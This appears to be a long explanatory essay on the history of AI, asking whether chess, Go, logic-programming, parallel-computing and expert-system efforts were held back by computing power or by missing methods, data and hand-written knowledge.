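Most AI researchers before 1990 had about 1 MIPS. At that speed, an engine of this kind could have examined about 4,000 to 8,000 positions in the three minutes tournament rules allowed per move. Houdini would have been rated roughly 1600 to 1900, the level of a decent club player, and doubling its speed would have added about 240 to 280 points. So even with the methods of 2013, a chess program on a 1-MIPS machine would have been limited mainly by speed. A program designed for such a slow machine might have played somewhat better.

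### Better programs or bigger computers?

Programmers test each engine on the computers of their own day, so a new engine may beat an old one partly because it suits faster machines. Paul Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered up to $10,000 for a pair of experiments to separate this effect from other software progress. The first would measure how little of the old machine's computing power the new engine needs to beat the old one. The second would measure how much extra computing power the old engine needs to match the new one on new hardware. If the new engine needs 1% of the old machine's power, and the old engine needs 10,000 times the new machine's, then the software has improved a hundredfold on old hardware and 10,000-fold on new hardware. The extra factor of 100 comes from adapting to bigger computers.

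Hippke tried the second experiment in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Rebel 6, a 1990s engine, lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, so the gap was too large to measure this way. He then compared Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021). The older version needed 32 times the compute to match the newer one. Good desktop processors had become only about eight times faster in those years, which was worth 189 rating points to the older version. The total gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the developers' own tests, which exaggerate differences because they play one version against another. Faster hardware therefore explains 30% to 50% of the progress, and better software explains the rest. But Hippke tested only games lasting half a minute or less.

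Regan mentions another test in which better software outweighed faster hardware. In 2014, an engine running on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware fifty times faster.

New software had a smaller advantage in the first experiment, which used old hardware. At its largest, Stockfish 8's lead over older engines was equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times more compute, but the lead shrank on machines as slow as the 386 computers of the 1980s. Some of the later methods therefore seem to help only when a program can search fairly deeply. Researchers have made similar comparisons for SAT solvers, programs that look for a solution to logical conditions.

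The effect of hardware looks smaller in these tests than in historical trends. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that computing power explained 88% of the variation in strength among chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. But software also improved over those years, so some of the gain attributed to hardware came from software. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes a case where the two are easier to separate. In 2008, the Swedish association that rates chess programs began using faster computers, and the average program on its list gained 120 points.

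### Could anyone in 1994 have tuned Stockfish?

Christiano wanted to leave out knowledge that engines had gained from large amounts of computing, such as opening moves learned from millions of games. Stockfish's evaluation function raises the same problem because it combines many features of a position, and Regan notes that programmers now set the weights of such features by massive testing. A 1994 desktop may have been fast enough to run the finished engine but too slow to help develop it.

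A change worth five Elo points raises a program's expected score against its old version from 50% to 50.7%. By Heinz's formula, distinguishing this from luck takes about 18,600 games, or 13 days on one computer at a minute per game. A commenter on Christiano's post estimated that Stockfish had gained 700 points in about eight years, which would be 140 such changes. If one idea in ten worked, the developers would have needed 1,400 tests, or about 50 years on one computer.

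IBM could easily have bought the fifty desktops needed to run that many tests in a year. But in one-minute games, the machines of 1994 would have searched only a few moves ahead, and weights that work in shallow searches may not work in deep ones. By Hippke's figures, a good desktop processor of 2021 examined more than 11,000 times as many positions a second as a 75 MHz Pentium. The Pentium would have needed about eight days to examine as many positions as the newer processor did in a one-minute game. Even in 1999 and 2000, Heinz's 17,150 games took several computers months.

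A well-funded team could therefore probably have built a much better engine than those of 1994, but not Stockfish 8. This is a search constraint, because the finished program could run on the old machine, but the trials that produced it needed far more computing power.

### Why faster machines helped less in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board and try to surround territory. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, searching one level deeper at the start of a Go game takes about 19 times as much work (the square root of the 361 possible first moves). Doubling a computer's speed therefore deepens the search by about a quarter of a level, compared with two-fifths in chess.

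That would have slowed progress without stopping it. The more serious problem was the evaluation function. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. In Go, most stones stay on the board, and a group's value depends on whether the opponent can eventually capture it, which may take dozens of moves to settle. Programmers before 2006 mostly relied on handwritten rules and patterns, which were often wrong. Searching more positions doesn't help much if the program misjudges them, so faster machines didn't make these programs much stronger.

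Neil Thompson and colleagues could not measure how closely the strength of the earliest Go programs tracked their computing power, because few records of that computing power survive. For 104 results since 1990, computing power explained 49% of the variation in strength. Programs were typically about 400 points from the trend line, more than twice as far as in chess, so two Go programs with the same computing power could differ greatly in strength.

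### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no handwritten evaluation. It plays the rest of the game at random many times and counts how often each side wins.

1. Starting from the current position, the program moves down a tree of positions it has already examined. At each one it picks the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N/n), where n is how often it has tried the move, w is how many of those games it won, N is the number of times it has visited the position and c is a constant.
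2. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds it.
3. From there, it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
4. It adds the result to the record of every move it chose on the way down.

When time runs out, it usually plays the move it has tried most often.

The first part of the formula favours moves that have won often, and the second favours moves with few trials. Suppose move A has won 48 of 80 random games and move B has won 9 of 20. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.45 + 0.48 = 0.93. The program tries B next, in case its lower win rate was bad luck. If B keeps losing, its score falls and the program goes back to A.

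Random players play Go badly, but they still win more often from strong positions than from weak ones, so a program can estimate a position's strength from their win rate. Extra compute makes these estimates more accurate, since playing four times as many games halves the random error. It also lets the program search deeper along the most promising moves. Programs could now play better on faster hardware without anyone writing new rules.

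Neil Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points in Go, or 74 per doubling, almost the same as in chess. This estimate compares different programs over many years, so it includes the improvement from Monte Carlo tree search and doesn't show how much one program would gain from more time.

A program using the method reached 1 dan, an advanced amateur rank, on a small 9 × 9 board. In a rough calculation that assumes 100 moves per random game and 1,000 instructions per move, a 100-MIPS personal computer of 1997 could play 30,000 random games on that board in half a minute. A 1-MIPS machine could play only 300. With ten candidate moves, each would get 30 games, and its estimated win rate would have an error of about nine percentage points. The method therefore probably arrived several years after ordinary computers could use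 it, but it would have worked badly on the usual machine of 1990.

### AlphaGo

In 2015 AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, four games to one.

AlphaGo combined tree search with convolutional networks. DeepMind trained a policy network to predict the next move in about 30 million positions from strong players' games, and AlphaGo used the network's predictions to focus its search on a few plausible moves. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by having it play against itself, and used positions from the copy's games to train a value network, which predicts the winner from a board position. AlphaGo judged each new position by averaging this prediction with the result of a quick playout.

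Neil Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov. They had to treat very different kinds of processors as equivalent, so the true figure may be much higher. But even with alpha-beta pruning, each extra level of search in Go takes 19 times as much computation, so 7,500 times the power allows only three more levels. A much faster machine of Deep Blue's kind would still have needed a way to judge the positions it reached.

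That estimate leaves out the training that gave AlphaGo its judgement. DeepMind trained the first policy network for about three weeks on 50 graphics processors. Even if each was no faster than either of the two Krizhevsky used to train AlexNet, this took more than 90 times as much calculation as AlexNet's training. ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, would have needed between two and a half and nine years to train the same network.

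A trained network can play well with very little computing. A commenter on Christiano's post points out that KataGo, an open-source successor, ranks at 5 dan on an online Go server using one processor core and a single playout per move. The commenter says older programs could not reach that rank even on large clusters, and credits hardware that made neural networks practical, since the underlying algorithms were fairly old. That is a fair point about training, but it doesn't explain why Go programs didn't use Monte Carlo tree search until 2006. Before then, they mainly lacked a method that could make good use of speed. By 2015, the best method also needed far more training compute than anyone could have supplied in the 1990s.

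### What chess had that other tasks lacked

Chess programs were unusually well suited to benefit from faster computers. The rules specify every legal move, so a program can generate future positions by itself. Shannon's design dates from 1949, and counting pieces gave a usable evaluation from the start. Programmers therefore had a working method that played better on faster machines, which makes chess a clear case of a running constraint. Sutton also uses chess as an example of the advantage of general methods that use more computation, though Deep Blue's builders also added a great deal of chess knowledge.

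Most other tasks in AI lacked these advantages. Go had exact rules, but programs had no good way to judge a position. Recognising a cup in a photograph has no equivalent of legal moves, and a program can't measure how close it is to the answer by anything as simple as counting pieces.

Deep Blue's hardware was also too specialised to help with other problems, such as reading a sentence or recognising a face, because its chips had circuits for finding checks, captures and weak pawns. Hsu thought the skills behind it could be used to master other games, and suggested shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In 1999 he still expected Go to remain beyond computers in the near future.

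## Parallel machines built for AI: the Fifth Generation project and the Connection Machine

Deep Blue's chips could only play chess, but two well-funded projects of the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American Connection Machine, had a much wider aim. Both divided work among hundreds or thousands of processors, and the people behind them hoped to build machines that would think. If AI had lacked only computing power, these projects should have achieved far more than other AI research.

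### A national project for logical reasoning

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and set up a Tokyo laboratory, the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT), to run it. The announced goal was a machine that could think, talk and respond to spoken commands, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports an investment of ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and a staff of around 100 young engineers.

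According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, the central function of future computers would be drawing logical conclusions from stored knowledge. ICOT therefore chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes facts and rules instead of step-by-step instructions. Suppose a program contains the facts that Ann is Bob's parent and that Bob is Carol's parent, and a rule that X is Z's grandparent if X is the parent of some Y and Y is the parent of Z. To find Carol's grandparent, the system looks for facts that satisfy the rule's conditions. If one attempt fails, it goes back and tries another. Several processors can often work on different parts of such a search at once, so logic programming seemed to suit parallel machines.

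The project measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where one inference is roughly one use of a rule. Its target was 100 million to 1 billion LIPS, at a time when a workstation ran at about 100,000.

ICOT began with single-processor workstations for its own programmers. Nishikawa, Yokota and colleagues estimated that the first model would reach 20,000 to 30,000 logical inferences per second (LIPS). Work on the parallel machines went more slowly than planned. In 1989 ICOT had a machine with 64 processors, and one American analyst pointed out that the project had originally promised 1,000. By 1992 ICOT had built five models of its parallel inference machine. The largest, PIM/p, could hold 512 processors and, according to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, 16 gigabytes of memory.

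Estimates of its speed differ. ICOT's *What is PIM?* gives about 250 million LIPS for the full PIM/p. A later evaluation by Feigenbaum and colleagues reported 150 million. Tärnlund put the machines at about 100 million in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, though he noted that these might not be quite the original LIPS. All three figures meet the lower end of the target.

### What ran on the machines

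ICOT wrote nearly all its software in KL1, its own parallel logic language. The software included an operating system of about 133,000 lines, a theorem prover, a database of biological information, a legal reasoning system and a program that generated other programs. ICOT reported that these applications ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor.

In June 1992 ICOT asked foreign researchers to evaluate the project. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the project an "outstanding success" as science, but thought its economic impact so far was probably close to zero. He acknowledged that his sympathy for logic programming might bias him. Michard (1992), in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, was less impressed by the demonstrations, because people had developed similar applications on more traditional computers. Clark (1992),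 in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, admired the work but told ICOT that it still needed a "killer" application.

Warren, in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, thought ICOT had perhaps put too much effort into hardware and operating systems, and too little into the knowledge-processing software central to the original idea. Feigenbaum and colleagues found that the applications never got beyond demonstrations and that Japan's computer manufacturers lost interest.

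Journalists were harsher. A New York Times story from June 1992, which Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, described the project as fizzling out after missing many of its goals, with the government ready to give the software away. It also credited the project with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers. The critics and the evaluators disagreed mainly about whether to judge the project as basic research or by its early promises, and nobody argued that it had produced a machine that could hold a conversation.

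### Why faster inference did not bring understanding

A logic program can draw only the conclusions that follow from its facts and rules. The family program above will find Carol's grandparent, but it can't determine whether Ann is likely to be older than Carol unless someone adds a rule about the ages of parents. Goldstein and Papert had argued in the 1970s that understanding everyday language takes a large amount of such knowledge, and ICOT's programs had it only if someone wrote it in.

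Speed helps when a program has the right rules but must try many combinations of them, though even then the benefit is limited. Suppose ten rules could apply at each step. In one minute, a workstation doing 100,000 inferences per second can try every chain of up to six steps, and a parallel machine doing 150 million per second can try every chain of up to nine. Neither machine can search far enough to solve a problem that needs a chain of fifteen steps, unless the program has information about which rules to ignore.

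Speech recognition shows how much the missing knowledge mattered. ICOT equated 250 million LIPS with about 3.6 billion instructions per second, 36 times the power of the special circuitry in the speech recogniser Sphinx II. But Sphinx II had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings. People can't write down rules for how every speaker pronounces every word, so a machine built to apply written rules had few to apply, however fast it was.

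By 1989 the leaders of the Fifth Generation project acknowledged that they had not made the AI advances they had expected. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, told the Los Angeles Times that the main goal was now parallel processing and the programming for it, rather than language understanding.

### How ordinary workstations caught up

ICOT's engineers gave their processors special circuits for logic programming, but ordinary processors soon ran logic programs just as fast. Van Roy (1993), in *1983–1993: The Wonder Years of Sequential Prolog Implementation*, compared systems for running Prolog, the best-known logic language. Most of the speeds below come from his timings of one small test, which reverses a 30-item list in 496 inferences.

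| Machine | Date | Inferences per second |
|---|---|---|
| DEC-10, a version of the PDP-10 | 1977 | 9,000 |
| ICOT's second workstation, PSI-II | 1986 | 380,000 |
| Sun-3 workstation | late 1980s | 100,000 |
| SPARCstation 1+, an ordinary workstation | 1991 | 1.1 million |
| Workstation with a MIPS processor | early 1990s | 3 million |
| One processor of the PIM/p | 1992 | 300,000 to 600,000 |

By this measure, about 140 SPARCstations would have matched the 150 million LIPS of ICOT's parallel machine, assuming no loss from dividing the work among them. Clark wrote that compilers for $5,000 workstations already performed about as well as ICOT's single-processor machines. At that price, 140 workstations would have cost $700,000.

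The test exaggerates the lead of the ordinary machines, because programmers had tuned their systems for it. Over five tests, the SPARCstation averaged less than twice the speed of the PSI-II, though the MIPS machine was still nearly nine times as fast. KL1 also had to do some work to coordinate processors, which Prolog did not.

Much of the improvement came from better compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions. On the same SPARCstation, the best Prolog system in Van Roy's comparison was about ten times as fast as the worst. Special circuits helped much less. On a Prolog chip designed at the University of California, Berkeley, they took up about a tenth of the active area and made programs 1.7 times as fast. Ordinary chips would make up that difference in about 16 months if they doubled in speed every 21 months.

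This was a common problem for specialised computers. Bibel, who still expected dedicated logic machines to win eventually, pointed out that by the time a special machine was ready, general-purpose ones had often become fast enough to beat it. Clark noted that the market for machines designed to run LISP had collapsed for the same reason. Stevens asked in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* whether special hardware gave knowledge-based systems a performance advantage over general-purpose hardware, and answered "NO".

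### The Connection Machine

Danny Hillis was inspired by the brain rather than by logic. As a student of Minsky's at MIT, he designed a computer with very many simple processors, each with its own small memory, so that most of the machine could be working at any moment. In an ordinary computer of the time, one fast processor did all the work while nearly all the memory sat idle. Hillis cofounded Thinking Machines in 1983, mainly to build his design so that he could use it for AI.

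The first model, the CM-1, had 65,536 processors, each handling one bit at a time. In *The Connection Machines CM-1 and CM-2*, Thiel describes its network as a twelve-dimensional cube, an arrangement that the physicist Richard Feynman suggested. Such a cube has 4,096 corners, and a message can travel between any two of them in at most twelve steps. All the processors carried out the same instruction at the same time on different data.

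Many computer scientists doubted that such a machine could be useful. They cited Amdahl's law, which limits how much extra processors can speed up a job. If 1% of the work has to run in sequence, even 65,536 processors can't make the job more than 100 times faster. Hillis later explained that this turned out not to matter much because people with bigger machines took on bigger problems, and most of the added work could run in parallel. When training a neural network, for example, a larger set of training examples can be divided among more processors.

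The CM-1 was hard to sell. Taubes (1995) reports in *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* that it cost $5 million, which few AI laboratories could afford. Other scientists had little use for it, because it couldn't run FORTRAN, their standard language, and had no circuits for decimal arithmetic. The company sold seven, most with DARPA subsidies.

Its successor, the CM-2, fixed both problems by adding an arithmetic unit for every 32 processors. Many early buyers did most of their computing on those 2,048 units and ignored the one-bit processors. Hillis recalled customers using Connection Machines to look for oil and design aeroplanes, and American Express bought two. By 1993 the four fastest computers in the world were Connection Machines, according to Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Corporation*, but AI had become a small part of their use.

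In 1991 the Wall Street Journal revealed that DARPA had subsidised the sale of about 24 of Thinking Machines' computers, and the government stopped the practice. The company lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994. Taubes blames bad management and a late, slow successor to the CM-2. In Web of Stories' *No future for Thinking Machines*, Hillis instead stresses export restrictions and government purchasing rules that favoured a competitor, Cray. But he also says he had seen that supercomputers would end up as boxes of standard microprocessors. The company's collapse is weak evidence about AI, because by then its success depended on selling supercomputers to scientists.

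### Neural networks on the Connection Machine

Researchers ran neural networks on the CM-2. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues placed one unit from each layer on each processor, together with the weights leading into it. Each processor multiplied an input by a weight, added the result to a running total and passed the input to its neighbour. Once every input had passed through every processor, each unit in the next layer had its total. The program also ran many copies of the network at once, each on a different training example, and added up the resulting weight changes.

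On a machine with 4,096 processors, this program made 2.5 million weight updates per second. Each update includes using a connection in the forward pass, sending the error back and adjusting the weight. Zhang and colleagues calculated that the full machine would make 40 million updates per second. They gave its speed for the forward pass alone as 180 million connections per second, compared with 50 million on a Cray X-MP supercomputer.

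In their tiny test, a network learned to clean up pictures of letters, digits and other symbols in which 30% of the pixels had random values. The network had 65,536 weights and trained on 64 pictures in about eleven minutes on the smaller machine. A full CM-2 would have run 1,024 copies of the network, each needing a different picture, so with only 64 pictures, 94% of the machine would have done no useful work. Zhang and colleagues' figure for the full machine assumes enough examples to fill it, far more than the 112 in Hinton's well-known experiment.

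IBM's experimental GF11 was faster. It had 566 processors and a maximum speed of 11 billion operations per second. In *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, Witbrock and Zagha (1989) report that it reached 900 million connections per second while training a network to turn written text into speech.

### Neural-network chips and Strategic Computing

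Around 1990, many companies, including Intel, Siemens, Philips and Texas Instruments, designed chips for neural networks. Reetuparna Das writes on the blog Computer Architecture Today that the chips were intended for translation, speech and image recognition, and automatic driving, much like today's AI chips.

One of the fastest designs was CNAPS, from the Oregon company Adaptive Solutions. McCartor's *Back Propagation Implementation on the Adaptive Solutions CNAPS Neurocomputer Chip* reports a simulation of eight of these chips on one board that reached 2.4 billion weight updates per second, nearly 60 times the speed of a full CM-2. Part of the gain came from using 16-bit whole numbers instead of 32-bit decimals. But each of the board's 512 processors had only 4 kilobytes of memory. The test network, with 956,000 weights, filled more than 90% of the board's memory, and AlexNet's weights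 alone would have needed about 460 chips.

CNAPS could run most of the neural network algorithms of its day, which made it more flexible than the chips LeCun criticised. Its small memory was therefore probably a greater handicap than any lack of flexibility.

DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which helped pay for the Connection Machine, began in 1983 partly in response to the Japanese project. DARPA wanted tanks that could steer themselves and weapons that could recognise targets and understand spoken orders. It got much faster computers, but the expert systems it relied on for AI did not scale. By the end of the decade DARPA had turned to problems such as climate modelling and protein folding, which needed enormous computing power but no AI. Its new target was a trillion operations per second, about the speed AlexNet's two graphics cards reached in 2012.

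### The machines in a common unit

A weight update takes about six arithmetic operations, so we can convert these speeds to operations per second and compare them with the 5.3 × 10¹⁷ operations that AlexNet's training took.

| Machine | Weight updates per second | Operations per second | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun-3 workstation | 34,000 | 200,000 | 82,000 years |
| Warp, with 10 processors, 1988 | 17 million | 100 million | 165 years |
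| Full CM-2, about 1990 | 40 million | 240 million | 70 years |
| PIM/p, 1992 | not measured | 90 million to 3.6 billion | 5 to 190 years |
| GF11, 1989 | 900 million | 5.4 billion | 3 years |
| Eight CNAPS chips, early 1990s | 2.4 billion | 14 billion | 14 months |
| AlexNet's two graphics cards, 2012 | not measured | 1.1 trillion | 5 to 6 days |

The PIM/p row is the roughest, because nobody seems to have published a neural network speed for that machine. The upper speed is based on one useful operation per instruction, and the lower on 40 instructions per operation, as on the Sun that trained the 1989 digit reader. The other times depend on the assumption that a convolutional network would have run as efficiently as the simpler networks in the tests. They also leave out memory limits, so the figure for the CNAPS board is purely theoretical.

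In 2016 Hillis told Web of Stories that the Connection Machine had the right idea but was too slow by "a factor of a thousand, maybe a million". That range is about right for the networks that made deep learning famous. The table gives a factor of about 4,600 for AlexNet. Hillis's own comparison was with DeepMind, which trained AlphaGo's first policy network in three weeks. The CM-2 was at least 100,000 times too slow to do the same.

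### Wrong method or too little compute?

These projects may have had plenty of compute but used it on the wrong method, or they may have had far too little compute for any method to work.

The first reading fits the Fifth Generation project well. Michard had seen similar applications on ordinary computers, so ICOT's large increase in computing power, with much the same method, had apparently added little to what the programs could do. Computing power was not the binding constraint for logic programs of this kind.

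The Connection Machine is a harder case because researchers did run backpropagation on it. It was clearly too slow for recognising photographs with the methods of 2012, but better methods would have closed much of the gap. The 2019 network that matched AlexNet with 44 times less compute would have taken about 19 months to train on the CM-2 and less than a month on the GF11, if the machines had kept up the same speeds. But training would also have required more than a million labelled photographs, which nobody had.

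Parallel machines could have solved smaller problems even without such advanced methods. In 2010, Cireşan and colleagues set a record on recognizing handwritten digits with a plain network that needed about 10¹⁵ weight updates. At 900 million updates per second, the GF11 could have made them in about two weeks in 1989, provided it had enough memory for the 12 million weights. The training procedure already existed, but researchers lacked a set of 60,000 digits, the trick of distorting every picture before each pass, and a reason to think that such a large network would work.

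Fast machines could also have helped people search for better techniques. At full speed, the CM-2 would have trained LeCun's 1989 digit reader in under five minutes instead of three days. The real gain would have been smaller. LeCun's program adjusted the weights after every digit, while a CM-2 running 1,024 copies of the network would have adjusted them only about seven times in each pass through the data, so it would probably have needed many more passes. Even if this wasted nine-tenths of the machine's speed, a run would have taken about 45 minutes. A team could have tried more designs in a week than in a year on LeCun's workstation.

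Few people could do this. A Connection Machine cost as much as 500 of Moravec's workstations, and most owners had bought theirs for other work. The shortage of compute that Hillis described did limit large networks, but limited access, data and interest were larger obstacles for small ones.

ICOT had enough money to remove the first of these. One per cent of the Fifth Generation budget would have bought about 400 workstations at $10,000 each, enough for nearly 50,000 three-day training runs a year. But ICOT chose logic programming in 1982, several years before backpropagation became widely known, and kept to it for a decade. Bibel praised that persistence as one of the project's major virtues. The New York Times wrote that it had become a liability, because the computer industry had gone in another direction.

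## Expert systems and the cost of entering knowledge by hand

ICOT's machines could apply rules very quickly, but people had to write the rules first. Teams that built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s also had to write rules, and some recorded how long this took and how fast their computers ran. Their figures can help show whether faster machines would have helped.

### A program with three rules

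This invented expert system has three rules about cars that won't start:

1. If the starter doesn't turn and the headlights are dim, the battery is flat.
2. If the battery is flat and less than two years old, the alternator isn't charging it.
3. If the alternator isn't charging the battery, check the drive belt before buying a new battery.

A driver types in that the starter doesn't turn, the headlights are dim and the battery is a year old. Both conditions of rule 1 hold, so the program adds the fact that the battery is flat. Rule 2 now applies, and its conclusion triggers rule 3, a process called forward chaining. In backward chaining, the program starts from a possible conclusion, such as a faulty alternator, finds the rules that would establish it, and asks only for the facts those rules need. If the driver asks why the belt matters, the program lists the rules and facts that led to the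 advice.

The program contains nothing else about cars. If the starter is broken and the headlights are dim because they are covered in mud, it will still attribute the problem to the battery and then the alternator, and give a coherent explanation.

### MYCIN and the specialists

The best test of an expert system against people was of MYCIN, Stanford's program for infectious disease. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain, from a county hospital's records. MYCIN had to choose drugs before a laboratory had identified the microbe. Five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student worked from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated all the prescriptions, including the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that one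 of the prescribers was a program.

| Prescriber | "Acceptable" ratings, out of 80 | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Average faculty specialist | 44 (55.5%) | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings over ten cases, which could easily be luck. But it clearly performed like a specialist, not a student. Yu and colleagues credited its detailed knowledge and the way it always considered rare diseases. In one case, a week of headaches was a subtle clue to tuberculosis.

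People, not MYCIN, examined the patients and wrote down what mattered, which is the part of the work that Moravec thought needed the most computing power. The rules also went out of date. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) notes that MYCIN's knowledge needed continual updating as journals reported new uses and side effects of drugs.

### XCON: from 250 rules to 6,200

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used an expert system called XCON to check orders for its VAX computers. Customers could choose from about 400 components, so nearly every order was different. Someone had to work out which parts were missing, where each part went and which cables connected them. DEC had tried and failed several times to write an ordinary program for this.

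McDermott's 1981 account, *The Formative Years*, describes how he built the first version, called R1, at Carnegie Mellon University. One typical rule has eight conditions. Roughly, the rule is that if the program is placing circuit boards, the next board connects terminals and a suitable slot is free, then the program should check for space on the panel.

| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | R1 handles simple orders |
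| September 1979 | 750 | R1 handles complicated orders |
| June 1980 | 500 | Four people have rewritten the program |
| December 1980 | 850 | New features and corrections |
| 1987 | 6,200 | XCON after seven years of growth |

In late 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. R1 did worse in everyday use. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although about a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

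XCON also needed constant maintenance. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that about half of the program's 6,200 rules changed every year, or roughly twelve every working day. The program was becoming harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language.

### The knowledge-acquisition bottleneck

The builders of expert systems called their main difficulty the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Part of it was that experts couldn't list what they knew. In spring 1979 McDermott guessed that R1 had half the knowledge it needed, but the number of rules tripled in five months. The experts usually noticed that a rule was missing only when R1 made a mistake. They swore that they had told him everything about two parts of the job, so he wrote fixed procedures for those. They were wrong, and he later had to replace the procedures with rules.

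A new rule can also change when an older one takes effect, because R1 applies the most specific rule when several match. By the end of 1979 R1 had many redundant rules, and cleaning them up took four person-months. McDermott still found that he could add two large features with almost no change to existing rules. Interactions between rules seem to have been manageable at 850 rules but much less so at 6,200.

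Expert systems failed abruptly outside their own subject. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) calls this brittleness and quotes McCarthy's complaint that such programs "usually do not recognize their own limitations". MYCIN lacked the general knowledge that a doctor falls back on when faced with an unfamiliar problem.

McDermott thought he was lucky not to have started with a harder computer. DEC nearly asked him to begin with the older PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components, and he believed that DEC would then never have adopted R1. The method suited tasks that were complicated enough to be worth automating but required little enough knowledge for a few people to write down.

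### Two to four hours per rule

McDermott's figures allow a rough estimate of the labor behind each rule. The first 250 rules took about three person-months, or 500 hours, which is two hours each. Reaching 750 took slightly less than a person-year in total, or at most 2.7 hours each. DEC's staff also spent three person-months describing the components. If all six experts sat through the whole check of 50 orders, that took another 350 hours. With the describing and checking included, the average rises to nearly four hours per rule.

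A million rules would take 1,000 to 2,000 person-years, at two to four hours each and 2,000 working hours a year. If half of them changed every year, as XCON's did, and each change took as long as a new rule, upkeep alone would occupy 500 to 1,000 people permanently. The same calculation for XCON's 6,200 rules gives three to six people. DEC had planned for five people to maintain the rules in 1980, so the estimate is at least plausible.

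### Were the computers too slow?

In 1979, R1 took an average of 2.5 minutes of processor time per order on a PDP-10. Orders then became more complicated and the program gained features, and the average reached 15 minutes after R1 moved to a VAX in August 1980. DEC wanted less than two minutes. Charles Forgy, who had designed R1's rule language, rewrote the software that applies the rules, and tests suggested that this would cut the time to about 1.5 minutes on the same machine.

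So speed was a nuisance, but cheap to fix. Even at 15 minutes each, 80,000 orders would have occupied one VAX for only 2.3 years. By Moravec's figures, a VAX cost about $100,000, and XCON saved that much every day and a half.

A faster computer would not have improved the answers either. R1 typically took 1,000 steps to complete an order, with an average of three options at each step. No computer could try all 3¹⁰⁰⁰ possible paths, but R1 almost never had to search because its rules picked an option at each step. A wrong or missing rule led to the same mistake at any speed, so the binding constraint on XCON was the time of engineers and experts.

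### Cyc: forty years of typing in common sense

Lenat wanted to fix brittleness by giving a program the general knowledge that people fall back on. In 1984 he started Cyc at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. Cyc is the longest test of the view that programs mainly lacked knowledge.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) give an example of how engineers entered knowledge into Cyc. When a sentence describes someone leading a horse into a barn, every reader knows that "its head" refers to the horse's head and "its roof" to the barn's roof. A Cyc engineer who came across the sentence would enter that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that is still usually true, such as that animals have heads.

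The 1985 plan was to encode 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia and all the common sense needed to understand them. A larger team would then copy and edit these entries to cover the other 30,000 or so articles. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years. The first article had three sentences about coke, the fuel, and understanding even those required knowing that people run industrial processes only if the product is worth more than the ingredients. Each early article needed dozens of new common-sense entries, but Lenat and colleagues expected the rate to fall to one new entry per ten articles.

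| Year | Labour | Rules | State of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 150 person-years expected | Few so far | Encyclopedia due in about ten years |
| 1995 | 100 person-years spent | 1 million | Cyc about to start learning from text |
| 2023 | 2,000 person-years spent | Tens of millions | Engineers still check each rule by hand |

Lenat (1995) reports in *CYC* that the first million rules took a person-century of work, or about 12 minutes per rule. That is less than anyone used to XCON would have expected. A rule such as "You have to be awake to eat" is short, and an engineer can supply it without a specialist.

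Lenat's failed forecast was that the million rules would form a critical mass that would let Cyc start learning by reading in the mid-1990s. By 2023 his team had done another 1,900 person-years of work, but Lenat and Marcus wrote that Cyc's knowledge was still often not deep or broad enough.

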